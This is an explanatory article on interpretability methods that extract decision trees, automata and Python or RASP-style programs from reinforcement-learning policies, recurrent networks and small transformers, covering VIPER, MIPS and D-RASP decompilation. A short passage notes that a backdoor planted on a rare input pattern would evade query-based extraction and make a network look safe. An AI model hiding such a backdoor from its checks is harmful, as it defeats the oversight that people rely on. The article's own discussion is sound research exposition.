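A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, and its policy is the function that picks an action in each situation. When a decision tree fitted to a record of a trained agent's behavior makes a mistake, it may reach situations that the agent never encountered, and the record doesn't show what the agent would do there.

VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama's *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), deals with this by letting the tree act. It looks up what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached, adds these answers to its data, and trains a new tree. After a number of rounds it keeps the best one. *MAVIPER* (2022) gives the weight that decides how often a situation $s$ appears in the training sample:

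$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the network's estimate of future reward after action $a$, and $V(s)$ is the estimate if the agent follows its own policy. The weight might be 1 on an empty road, where steering slightly left or right makes almost no difference, and 100 at the edge of a cliff. A small tree can't copy every decision the network makes, so VIPER concentrates on those where a mistake would greatly reduce future reward.

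The output can also be code. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to drive in a racing simulator, then searched for a readable program whose actions were as close as possible to the network's, using a template to narrow the search.

Readable programs usually earn less reward than the networks they are extracted from. According to the survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Verma and colleagues' programs perform worse than the neural networks, though still satisfactorily. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that if a tree is a poor fit for the network's policy, the extracted tree performs poorly. A larger tree can fit better but is harder to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that VIPER's deep trees give a rule for every action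 but are too big for a person to work through. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) limits its programs to a depth of four to keep them readable, although greater depth would allow stronger policies.

Copying a network may not be the best way to get a good tree, although a tree trained directly, without a network, can't explain one. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares VIPER with a method that trains the tree directly. The direct method usually took at most two hours. VIPER took up to eight, mostly to train the network, though neither implementation was optimised for speed.

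### Behaviour without mechanism

If a network with 30 binary inputs misbehaves on just one pattern, a million random queries have about a one in a thousand chance of hitting it. If someone planted that pattern as a backdoor, the extracted program will almost certainly make the network look safe.

Querying every input would solve this, but it wouldn't reveal how the network works. One network might compute XOR as "OR but not AND", and another as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both give the same answer for every input, so queries can't tell them apart. L* returns the smallest automaton it can find in either case. Zhang and colleagues accept this limitation for transformers, and describe the state transitions in their automata as more of a simulation than a true depiction.

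Many users don't need to know how a model chose its actions. An operator deciding when to stop an agent, for example, only needs a reliable warning. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds small state machines within milliseconds from only the recorded steps of language-model agents, and uses them to predict failures and stop bad runs early. This works as long as future runs resemble the recorded ones.

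A user who extracts a policy can also replace the network with the program. The program's differences from the network then matter only if they reduce reward, and anything proved about the program is true of the system in use. Verma and colleagues give this suitability for formal verification as one reason to want programs. If the network stays in use, a proof about the program applies to the network only on inputs where the two agree, and establishing which inputs those are takes a proof of equivalence because sampling can't do it.

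## How is a recurrent network turned into Python code?

An automaton needs a separate state for each thing it might have to remember. To output the sum of the last two numbers in a list, where each is an integer from 0 to 99, it needs a state for each of the 10,000 possible pairs. A programmer would instead keep two integers and update them with two short formulas. In February 2024 Michaud and colleagues published MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), a method that searches a network's hidden state for such variables and writes the formulas out as Python, without anyone inspecting the network. *Weights to Code* credits MIPS with pioneering this kind of extraction for recurrent networks.

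The networks all have the form

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th input, $y_i$ is the output at that step, and $h_i$ is the hidden state, which starts at zero. Both $f$ and $g$ are small feed-forward networks. A program therefore needs variables to replace $h$, a formula for $f$, a formula for $g$, and a loop.

### Finding a small network

MIPS trains its own network instead of starting from an existing one, and looks for the smallest that can do the task. Candidates vary in five numbers: the size of the hidden state, and the width and depth of $f$ and of $g$. MIPS ranks the roughly 75 million combinations by simplicity, giving priority to fewer layers in $g$, then fewer layers in $f$, then a smaller hidden state, and finally smaller widths. For each combination it tries, it trains five networks from different random starts, and accepts the combination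 if at least one network gets a whole test batch right. It moves to more complex combinations until one works, then searches back for the simplest that still does.

The resulting sizes often match what the task requires. To output the number $k$ steps back, a network has to store that number and every number since, and the search found a network with $k+1$ hidden dimensions. But the search ranks a small hidden state above a narrow layer, which can lead to strange choices. For the parity of the last two bits (whether the number of 1s is odd), it selected a network with one hidden dimension and 229 neurons in $f$, while the network for the parity of the last three bits has two hidden dimensions and only five neurons.

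### Cleaning up the weights

Even the smallest network usually has weights that look random, because many sets of weights compute the same thing. For example, a network can keep a running total with

$$h_i = h_{i-1} + 0.4x_i, \qquad y_i = 2.5h_i.$$

If we multiply the hidden state by 2.5, this becomes $h_i = h_{i-1} + x_i$ and $y_i = h_i$, with the same outputs.

A network with several hidden dimensions can also mix them together. Suppose $f$ is linear, so that

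$$h_i = Wh_{i-1} + Vx_i + b, \qquad y_i = G(Uh_i + c).$$

For any invertible matrix $A$, we can replace $W$ by $AWA^{-1}$, $V$ by $AV$, $b$ by $Ab$ and $U$ by $UA^{-1}$, and every output stays the same. MIPS uses this freedom to bring the weights into a standard form. It applies five "normalisers", always in the same order:

1. Whitening rescales the hidden state so that, over the training data, it varies equally in every direction. The only purpose is to make the next step numerically stable.
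2. The Jordan step tries to separate the hidden dimensions, so that the next value of each depends only on its own current value. This isn't always possible. A network that remembers recent inputs has to pass each one from slot to slot, and the Jordan normal form allows for this by letting a dimension also copy from its neighbour. The form is unstable, so MIPS has to treat nearly equal values as equal.
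3. The Toeplitz step uses transformations that leave $W$ alone but change $V$. It picks one that makes the input enter the hidden state in as few places as possible.
4. De-biasing looks for any part of $b$ that $W$ turns into zero. Such a part affects the current output but disappears by the next step, so MIPS moves it into the output bias $c$.
5. Quantisation rounds every weight that is within 0.01 of an integer.

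If $f$ isn't linear, MIPS computes $W$ as though the ReLUs were absent.

The task Sum_Last5, which asks for the sum of the last five numbers, shows how much this can help. Without the normalisers, MIPS extracted the program below, condensed so that each pass through the loop updates all five variables at once (`s` is the input list):

```
a, b, c, d, e = 198, -11, -3, 483, 0
for x in s:
    a, b, c, d, e = (
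        -b + c + 190,
        b - c - d - e + x + 480,
        b - e + 8,
        -b + e - x + 472,
        a + b - e - 187,
    )
    y = 483 - d
```

With the normalisers, it extracted this one, condensed in the same way:

```
a, b, c, d, e = 0, 0, 0, 0, 0
for x in s:
    a, b, c, d, e = x, a, b, c, d
    y = a + b + c + d + e
```

Both programs are correct and have five variables and six formulas. The second moves the numbers through a row of five slots, while the first uses the same information in a scrambled form. A reader has to work through its updates to see that `a` is 198 minus the sum of the two numbers before the current one, and that `e` is the number one step back plus the number four steps back. Michaud and colleagues report that in other cases they could extract a working program only by using the normalisers.

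### Turning hidden states into bits and integers

The hidden state still consists of real numbers. MIPS runs the network on the training data and records every hidden state as a point in space. When the inputs are discrete, the points tend to form tight clusters, and each cluster can serve as one state of a finite state machine. MIPS then checks whether the clusters correspond to combinations of bits or of integers.

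For a network that adds two binary numbers, about 10,000 hidden states fall into four clusters, matching the four possible values of two bits. The clusters carry no labels, so MIPS tries all 24 ways of assigning 00, 01, 10 and 11 to them and keeps the assignment that gives the shortest program. The number of possible assignments grows to 40,320 for three bits and about 21 trillion for four. That may be why MIPS solved the parity task for the last three bits, which needs eight states, but not for the last four, which needs sixteen.

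Integers show up as a lattice, a regular grid of points. In one dimension, suppose the hidden states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5. The greatest common divisor of these gaps is 1.5, so every point is a multiple of 1.5 plus a constant offset:

$$1.7 = 1.5 \times 1 + 0.2 \qquad 3.2 = 1.5 \times 2 + 0.2$$
$$6.2 = 1.5 \times 4 + 0.2 \qquad 7.7 = 1.5 \times 5 + 0.2$$

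The four hidden states therefore represent the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. The integer 3 would be at 4.7, but it never appeared in the data, so numbering the points from left to right would give some of them the wrong integers.

An offset of 1.7 would work just as well, and the integers would then be 0, 1, 3 and 4. The direction is also arbitrary, since the integers could run from right to left. This is where the strange constants in the extracted programs come from. The updates for the sum of the last two numbers are

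```
next_a = -b + x + 99
next_b = -x + 99
```

with `a` as the output and `next_` marking a variable's new value. Here `b` is 99 minus the previous input, so the first line adds the previous input to the current one.

Trained networks are never this exact. If the second point were at 3.21 instead of 3.2, the gaps would be 1.51, 2.99 and 1.5. Their greatest common divisor would be 0.01, and the recovered integers, counted from the first point, would be 0, 151, 450 and 600. MIPS avoids this by treating remainders below a threshold as zero when it computes the divisor. It tries thresholds between 0.001 and 1 and keeps the lattice with the shortest description. Large integers and points that lie off the lattice both make the description longer. MIPS also works from a small region of the hidden space, so that fewer errors accumulate.

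With two hidden dimensions, MIPS uses areas instead of gaps. The area of every parallelogram drawn between lattice points is a whole multiple of the smallest cell's area, so the greatest common divisor of these areas is the area of the cell. MIPS then finds a cell of that size, though it may be long and thin. For example, the vectors (3, 5) and (4, 7) generate the same grid as (1, 0) and (0, 1). To shorten the cell's sides, MIPS subtracts whole multiples of one from the other until neither can be shortened further. In higher dimensions it does the same with volumes.

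When $f$ is linear, MIPS can take a shortcut and read the directions of the lattice from the weights. An input contributes $V$ times its value to the current hidden state, $WV$ times to the next one, $W^2V$ times to the one after that, and so on. Because the inputs are integers, these vectors are the lattice directions. In the network that sums the last two numbers, only $V$ and $WV$ are clearly different from zero.

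### From tables to formulas

Once the hidden states are bits or integers, $f$ and $g$ are lookup tables. For the binary adder, one of the two hidden bits is the previous output, which has no effect on what happens next. The other is the carry. The table for $f$ comes down to eight rows:

| Carry | Bit of first number | Bit of second number | Output bit | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
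| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

MIPS next looks for a formula for each output column. For bits, it can always write the formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), though this can be clumsy. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, it also writes the function in terms of how many inputs are 1. It then returns the shortest correct formula. In binary addition, for example, the new carry is 1 when at least two of the three inputs are 1, and the output bit is 1 when an odd number of them are.

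The last step is to put the formulas into a template that has the loop already written. The result for the adder, condensed and with readable names in place of MIPS's single letters, is

```
def add(first, second):
    carry = 0
    total = []
    for p, q in zip(first, second):
        total.append(carry ^ p ^ q)
        carry = carry + p + q > 1
    return total
```

where `^` is Python's symbol for XOR. This is the ripple-carry adder, the method children learn for adding on paper, in binary. It starts with the lowest digit and carries the 1. For 3 + 1, the inputs are 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0 with the lowest digit first. The first two steps each output 0 and carry a 1, and the third outputs 1, which gives 0, 0, 1, or 4. The training data contained only sums, so the network had to come up with the carry by itself. Michaud and colleagues also proved with a theorem prover that the program adds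 every pair of ten-bit numbers correctly.

For integers, MIPS first tries a linear formula and rounds the coefficients. If the function isn't linear, it uses a brute-force search from an earlier program called AI Feynman. The search tries every valid formula of up to six symbols, where a symbol is a variable, a constant or an operation such as addition, multiplication, remainder or absolute value. It tests each formula on 100 data points and stops at the first that fits them all. If none fits, MIPS inserts a placeholder, so the program runs but gives wrong answers.

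### 62 tasks and a comparison with GPT-4 Turbo

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, each of which involves turning one or two lists of 10 or 20 integers into a new list. MIPS solved 32 of the tasks, meaning that its program was right on every test. They had dropped every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the success rate on arbitrary tasks would be lower.

Michaud and colleagues compared MIPS with GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 tasks, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison is now only of historical interest, and the conditions were not equal. GPT-4 Turbo received a single example of ten inputs and ten outputs and had three attempts to write the program. The networks trained on batches of 4,096 lists for at least 10,000 steps, or about 41 million lists counting repeats. GPT-4 Turbo may have failed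 some tasks just because it had too little data to infer the rule. Michaud and colleagues wanted to know whether the two approaches complement each other, and said that their benchmark could not show MIPS to be better than a language model.

The 32 successes are very unevenly spread over the kinds of formula that MIPS looks for:

| Step that finds the formula | Tasks | Solved by MIPS | Solved by GPT-4 Turbo |
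|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 18 | 17 | 12 |
| Boolean formula | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Brute-force search | 27 | 5 | 9 |
| None (MIPS not expected to succeed) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

MIPS almost always succeeds when the network is linear. Of its 17 linear programs, seven copy a number from the list, seven add numbers up, and three simulate simple physics, such as a mass on a spring. It usually fails when it has to search for a nonlinear integer formula, and one of its five successes there computes the difference between the last two numbers, which is a linear function.

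Michaud and colleagues think that MIPS could discover entirely new algorithms, because it learns from examples alone and uses no human code. This has not yet been shown. Its rediscovery of the adder is impressive, but the benchmark consists of small tasks that any programmer could solve.

### Why extraction fails

One of the two main causes of failure is noise in the lookup table. In the task Diff_Abs_Values, the network must subtract the absolute value of the previous number from that of the current one. The formula needs only five symbols, so it is short enough for the brute-force search to find. But the hidden states lie too far from a perfect lattice, and MIPS assigns the wrong integer to a few of them. The search accepts only formulas that fit every point, so a few wrong entries rule out the correct formula. A person reading the table could guess the formula and ignore the errors. Michaud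 and colleagues suggest extracting the formula from a narrower range of numbers and then generalising. They say that many of their failures were near misses.

The other cause is that some networks don't work with discrete values. In the three Majority tasks, the network must output the integer that has appeared most often so far, with inputs drawn from 0 and 1, from 0 to 2, or from 0 to 3. For 0 and 1, a programmer would keep one counter, adding 1 for each 1 and subtracting 1 for each 0. A network's counts only need to be distinguishable, so they may be unevenly spaced, and unevenly spaced points don't form a lattice. MIPS failed on all three tasks, which Michaud and colleagues attribute to continuous variables in the hidden state. Rounding might fix a noisy table, but it can't fix this because there is no underlying grid to round to.

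Some failures seem to have other causes. The network for the largest number seen so far has one hidden dimension and just two neurons in $f$, and its measured test error is zero, yet MIPS found no program. The problem is probably the language of formulas. The search has no maximum operation, and the usual substitute,

$$\max(a,b) = \frac{a + b + |a-b|}{2},$$

has more than six symbols and requires a division, which the search also lacks. Addition modulo 8 is a different case. The formula is as simple as the one for addition modulo 3, which MIPS did find, but the smallest network that the search found has 67 hidden dimensions, although a program would need only one variable with eight possible values. A short program for a task doesn't guarantee that a network trained on it will have a simple hidden state.

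A richer set of formulas would help with the maximum, and *Weights to Code* handles continuous values by extracting formulas over real numbers from its Discrete Transformer. But it also fell short on the three tasks it tested that MIPS had failed. Its extracted programs were right 98% of the time on balanced parentheses, 67% on binary division by three, and 2% on the motion of a particle in a magnetic field, which is the only linear task that MIPS failed.

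## How is an ordinarily trained transformer turned into a program?

MIPS could write a loop because a recurrent network updates the same few variables each time it reads an item. A transformer instead works on every position of its input at once, and positions get information directly from one another, so a program extracted from it needs different basic operations.

### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

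A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which may be letters, numbers or pieces of words. The network looks up a vector for each token and another for its position, and adds the two. The sum is the initial value of the residual stream, a list of perhaps 64 numbers for each position. Every later part of the network takes its input from this list and adds its output to it.

A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions using one or more heads. Each head computes a query from the residual stream at the current position, and a key at that position and every earlier one. Multiplying the query by a key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to take a weighted average of information from those positions. The second part is a small feed-forward network (MLP), which processes each position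 separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

All this adding makes the model's internal state hard to interpret, because after one layer the same 64 numbers contain the token, the position, and the outputs of every head and the MLP in a single sum.

### A language for transformers

In *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a language for writing programs that a transformer could run. Its `select` operation compares positions and returns a grid of yes-or-no answers, and `aggregate` averages the values at the selected positions. For example, to reverse a string of length $n$, a program selects position $n-1-i$ for each position $i$, counting from 0, and aggregates the tokens there. The remaining operations work on one position at a time. *Tracr* (2023) presents a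 compiler that translates RASP programs into transformer weights. A `select` and `aggregate` pair corresponds roughly to an attention head, and an operation on single positions to an MLP.

A transformer that could run a program may still do something else after training. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on tasks for which they had written RASP programs, and compared the transformers' attention patterns with those of the programs. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the similarity varied, and for string reversal the patterns only partly matched.

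*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) links RASP to length generalisation, meaning correct behaviour on inputs longer than any seen in training. Short RASP programs define functions that are easy for a transformer to represent. The paper conjectures that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle long ones if the task has a short RASP program. If that is why some transformers generalise, it should be possible to find the programs in their weights.

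### An exact translation

Huang and colleagues looked for them. Their version of the language, D-RASP (for "decompiled"), starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. At each position, `token` is a list with a 1 in the place of the current token and 0 everywhere else, and `pos` does the same for positions. The `select` operation returns scores instead of yes-or-no answers. For a query variable $v_q$ at position $i$ and a key variable $v_k$ at position $s$, the score is

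$$\alpha(i,s) = v_q(i)^\top A\, v_k(s),$$

where the matrix $A$ is part of the program. If both variables are tokens, the entry of $A$ in row "b" and column "o" is the score that a "b" gives to an earlier "o". So the rows and columns have names, which the 64 numbers of the residual stream do not.

We can get these matrices from the weights by multiplying out. Write $t_i$ and $p_i$ for `token` and `pos` at position $i$. The residual stream starts as $Et_i + Pp_i$, where $E$ and $P$ hold the token and position vectors. With query and key matrices $Q$ and $K$, the attention score is

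$$(Et_i + Pp_i)^\top Q^\top K\,(Et_s + Pp_s).$$

This is a sum of four products: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each becomes a `select` line. For token with token, $A = E^\top Q^\top K E$. The head's output also splits into an average of tokens and an average of positions, each of which becomes an `aggregate` line. An MLP becomes a single operation on each position, because it isn't linear and can't be split this way. Finally, a `project` line for each variable gives its contribution to the logits. A transformer with one layer and one head becomes a program of 13 lines.

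Before each part of a layer, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the residual stream from every entry and divides by the standard deviation. The divisor depends on everything in the stream, so the four products no longer separate. Huang and colleagues replace the divisor with a trained constant. They prove that the translation is exact if this replacement doesn't change the network's behaviour. In practice a small change is acceptable, but in some networks the change is too large.

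The other problem is the program's size. In a layer with four heads, each head adds an averaged copy of both starting variables, which makes 10 variables. The method tries to give each variable its own MLP operation, because operations with a single input are easier to interpret. Doing this for all 10 brings the total to 20. Each further layer also multiplies the number of variables by ten, so a fourth layer starts with 2,000. Each of its four heads needs a `select` line for every pair of variables, which adds 16 million lines. The full translation of a network with four layers of four heads has 16,201,616 lines.

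### Causal pruning

Most of those lines do nothing useful. To test whether a variable matters, the method replaces it with the same constant for every input, so it carries no information. If the network's output hardly changes, the variable can be removed. This test is causal because it measures what happens when the information is missing.

Millions of separate tests would take too long, so the method puts a gate on every connection and trains all the gates together. A gate mixes the real value with the constant. Training minimises

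$$\text{change in output} + \lambda \times \text{number of connections kept},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of a connection. Huang and colleagues never write out the full program. They first prune the connections between whole heads and MLPs, then the separate paths through whatever is left, and only then the individual `select` lines. Different values of $\lambda$ give a range of programs, from long and faithful to short and loose. They choose the shortest whose match accuracy is at least 90%.

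The next step replaces the learned matrices with primitives, which are named matrices from a small library. The primitive `k==q` gives a high score where key and query are equal, and `k==q-1`, applied to positions, gives a high score to the position just before the current one. The method tries the primitives in a fixed order and accepts the first that keeps at least 95% of the pruned program's match accuracy. If none does, it pushes the entries of the matrix towards zero and towards whole numbers. A similar library for MLPs includes an operation that puts a 1 at the largest entry of a list and 0 everywhere else.

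### The most frequent letter

One of the tasks is to find the most frequent letter in a string. Huang and colleagues trained a network with one layer and another with four, each with four heads per layer. Their translations have 56 and 16,201,616 lines, and both shrink to the same three:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

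Huang and colleagues demonstrate the program on the string "o b r o". The input also has a start marker before the string and a separator after it, so the network has processed six tokens when it reaches the separator. The first line of the program has an empty list of selectors, so every token gets the same weight. The variable `a1` therefore contains each token's share of the six: one third for "o", and one sixth each for "b", "r" and the two markers.

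The second line uses each letter's share as that letter's logit and ignores the markers. The primitives are scaled by 10,000, so "o" gets about 3,333 and "b" and "r" get about 1,667. After softmax, "o" has nearly all the probability.

Shares are enough here, but some tasks need actual counts. One network had to track brackets nested at most four deep. Its program also starts by averaging all the tokens, then compares the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share is $1/n$ after $n$ tokens. Another opening bracket is allowed if

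$$\frac{\text{opened}}{n} - \frac{\text{closed}}{n} < 4 \times \frac{1}{n},$$

which is the same as saying that fewer than four brackets are open.

### Copying a list

The program for copying a list in which no number occurs twice uses attention twice. In slightly simplified notation, it is

```
1. s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
2. a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
3. s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
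4. a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
5. logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
6. logits2 = project(op=(out==END))
7. prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9, and the network has already written 14 and 23 after the separator. For each position, line 1 selects the position just before it, and line 2 copies the token there into `a1`. At the 6 in the original list, `a1` is therefore 23.

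Line 3 takes the current token, 23, and looks for positions where `a1` is also 23. The only match is the position of the 6. Line 4 copies the token at that position, so `a2` is 6, and line 5 turns it into the prediction. The separator doesn't occur in the list, so a special case in the selectors makes the network start with 14. After the 9, there is nothing left to copy, and line 6 shifts the prediction to the end marker.

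Lines 3 and 4 are an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Olsson and others described induction heads in language models in 2022, and theoretical work had proposed this mechanism for copying. The pipeline found the mechanism without any hint to look for it, although a person had put the two matrices the mechanism needs, `k==q` and `k==q-1`, into the library.

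To copy a sequence in which numbers can repeat but pairs of neighbouring numbers cannot, the network has to match two tokens instead of one. Huang and colleagues extracted programs from two stages in the training of a network on this task. At step 3,300, the network matched the two tokens with separate selectors and added the scores. The final network combined three tokens at a time into one large variable, with an entry for every possible triple, and matched the triples. The final network was no better at copying than the network at step 3,300, but its program was harder to read and matched the network's behaviour less well (91% against 99%).

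### Which networks could be decompiled

The networks were small versions of GPT-2 with one, two or four layers. Huang and colleagues trained them on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. For each task they tried many settings and kept the network that generalised best, sometimes with a few others for comparison. They measured match accuracy on random inputs of all lengths up to 150.

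| Kind of task | Generalised to longer inputs | Decompiled | Did not generalise | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

No network generalised on three of the algorithmic tasks: parity, binary addition, and copying strings with many repetitions. The D-RASP pipeline returned nothing for its parity network. This is less misleading than the output of Adriaensen and Maene's query-based extraction, which twice returned a perfect two-state machine for a transformer that could not do parity on long strings.

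The networks for five formal languages in the second row generalised but could not be decompiled, which is awkward for the theory. All five need real layer normalisation. One of the languages has no program in C-RASP, the dialect that theorists use to predict length generalisation, so this failure fits the theory. Another consists of brackets nested at most three deep. The method worked for maximum depths of two, four and twelve, so the task itself is unlikely to be the obstacle. Huang and colleagues accept that their method can miss a short program when layer normalisation can't be made linear. They think this is uncommon, although five in 14 seems fairly common.

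They also trained ten networks for each of the eight successful tasks, changing only the random seed. "Generalised" here means an accuracy of about 90% or higher on inputs of length 101 to 150. The last two columns count the different results among the decompiled networks.

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different pruned graphs | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
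| Majority of bits | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated token | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Whether a network generalises is strongly but not perfectly linked to whether it can be decompiled. Two networks for interleaved majorities and at least one for reverse copying could be decompiled even though they did not generalise, while three networks for copying without repeated pairs generalised but could not be decompiled.

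One objection to the design is that a network that fails on long inputs may give erratic answers there, which no short program could match, so a failure to decompile it would be unsurprising. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were nearly perfect on the training lengths but poor on long inputs. When they required a match only up to length 50, three of the six could be decompiled, so the objection explains those failures. For the other three, match accuracy stayed near zero even on inputs that the networks handled almost perfectly.

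### How much of the program is readable

The 90% threshold is stricter for tasks with long outputs. A copy of 100 numbers counts as a mismatch if a single number differs, so a program that agrees with the network on 99.9% of individual numbers would only just pass. Finding the most frequent letter takes only one answer per string, and the extracted program agrees with the one-layer network on 99% of strings.

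But the network's mistakes fall in the remaining 1%. On the longest strings, the network is right 98.4% of the time, while the extracted program is right on almost every string. The program describes the method the network roughly follows, but not what causes the network's errors.

Replacing the learned matrices with the primitives can also lower accuracy. Match accuracy falls from 92% to 80% in one program for interleaved majorities, and from 94% to 86% in one for counting. Both results are below the threshold for success. Other networks trained on the same two tasks gave programs that stayed above it.

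More often, no primitive fits. Across the extracted programs, primitives replaced 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLPs. The rest are heatmaps, pictures of a matrix or of sample inputs and outputs that a person has to interpret. The sorting program shows what this means. It has only five lines:

```
1. s1 = select(q=token, k=token, op=A)
2. a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
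3. new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
4. logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
5. prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The vocabulary contains 150 numbers, so the matrix `A` has more than 22,000 entries, and line 3 is still a neural network. Huang and colleagues inspected both to work out what they do. The entries of `A` are largest where the key is slightly larger than the query, so each number gives most weight to the next larger one in the list. Line 3 then picks the token with the largest share of the weight. For the list 10, 15, 4, 9, the program outputs 4 after the separator, then 9 after 4, and so on up to 15. When the query is 15, no number in the list is larger, so the weights spread out, which line 3 turns into the end marker.

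This explanation is convincing, but it comes from a person reading a picture, not from the five lines alone. *Decompiling Transformers*, by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, has an online collection of the programs where readers can click on a line to see the matrix behind it. Huang and colleagues argue that people can still interpret these matrices by hand because the rows and columns stand for tokens or positions. That holds for all the programs they extracted. In principle, an MLP whose output passes through attention into another MLP could produce a variable whose dimensions don't stand for either.

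They tested only networks with GPT-2's position encoding, which learns a separate vector for each position, while current language models typically encode positions in other ways. They chose this encoding because the theory of length generalisation is best developed for it, and they point out that many of their programs don't use positions at all.

### Programs and circuits

Researchers usually study the inside of a transformer by looking for a circuit. They treat the network as a graph, with attention heads and MLPs as nodes, and search for a small subgraph that is enough to produce a certain behaviour. Causal pruning comes from this work. But a circuit only shows which connections matter, and researchers still have to find out what each component does.

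Circuits also tend to fit only one input template. A researcher might study sentences in which the important word is always the fourth, and find a connection from position four to the answer. In the copying task, the pair of tokens that determines the next number can be anywhere in the list, so a circuit would need connections from every position, and a longer list would need a larger circuit. The program does this with one `select` and one `aggregate`, whatever the length of the list.

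Another advantage is that networks trained with different random seeds can give the same program even when their pruned graphs differ. Ten networks learned to find the most frequent letter. Pruning left seven different graphs, since it doesn't matter which of the four heads does the averaging, but all ten networks gave the same program. Three other tasks also had fewer programs than graphs.

Nobody knows whether any of this carries over to large language models. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short RASP program, because its training data is too varied, but that it may contain short programs for particular tasks. Their best evidence is induction heads, which researchers have found in real language models and which use the same mechanism that the copying program describes. Huang and colleagues have not yet tried to extract such a program from a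 language model.

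## Can a network be trained so that its program is easy to read off?

Huang and colleagues started with transformers that were already trained, and spent much of their effort separating variables that were added together in the residual stream. Other researchers restrict the network before training, so that whatever it learns is already close to a program.

The difficulty is that training works by small adjustments. An attention head in a program compares either tokens or positions, with nothing in between, but training needs something in between so that it can move gradually towards the better option. The usual solution is to give each option a score, turn the scores into weights with softmax, and let the network use the weighted mixture. Dividing the scores by a number called the temperature controls how even the mixture is. For two options with scores of 2 and 1, the weights are:

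| Temperature | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

Training starts at a high temperature and lowers it until every mixture is nearly a single choice. The method then keeps only the top option from each mixture. The resulting network can perform worse than it did with the mixtures, and a network limited to these options may be unable to do what an ordinary network can.

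### Transformer Programs

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) applies this idea to transformers. In this design, each head writes its output to a new slot instead of adding it to a shared list of numbers. A network with two layers of one head each therefore has four separate variables: the token, the position, and the output of each head.

For each head, training selects one variable as the query, one as the key and one as the value, along with a table that assigns exactly one key value to each query value. At each position, the head copies the value from the closest position with the matching key. A second kind of head counts the matches instead. Each feed-forward part reads two variables, so the method can write it out as a lookup table by trying every pair of values.

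Each of these choices translates directly into Python. One head in a network that sorts short lists became a function with these two main branches:

```
def predicate(position, token):
    if position in {1, 2}:
        return token == "1"
    if position in {3, 4, 5, 6}:
        return token == "4"
```

Early in the output, if the list contains a 1, the head makes the network more likely to output 1. Later in the output, it does the same for 4. The whole program is about 300 lines long and combines many such rules of thumb.

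The method can also find neat solutions. In one toy task, the network receives a sequence of letters and numbers, such as "a1b2b2a", and must output the number that followed the final letter when it appeared earlier, here 1. The network's two heads learned to work together as an induction head, the mechanism that Huang and colleagues found in ordinary transformers that copy lists.

The programs got more than 99% of the output tokens right on five of seven algorithmic tasks, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. Standard transformers did better on most of the tasks, and the gap in accuracy grew to over 50% in the hardest case when inputs were longer and had more symbols. The restricted networks did relatively well on real text, with an F1 score of 76.1 for finding names in news articles, compared with 70.5 for a small standard transformer.

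Friedman and colleagues blame the training more than the restrictions. A short program with two layers and one head in each can reverse a string within the restrictions, but networks of this size trained from random starting values got only about 24% of tokens right on strings of length up to 16. The researchers then set the attention choices and the feed-forward inputs by hand and let training fill in the rest, and two of three runs reached 99.9%. When they left one of the four attention settings random, accuracy stayed below 45% in three of the four cases.

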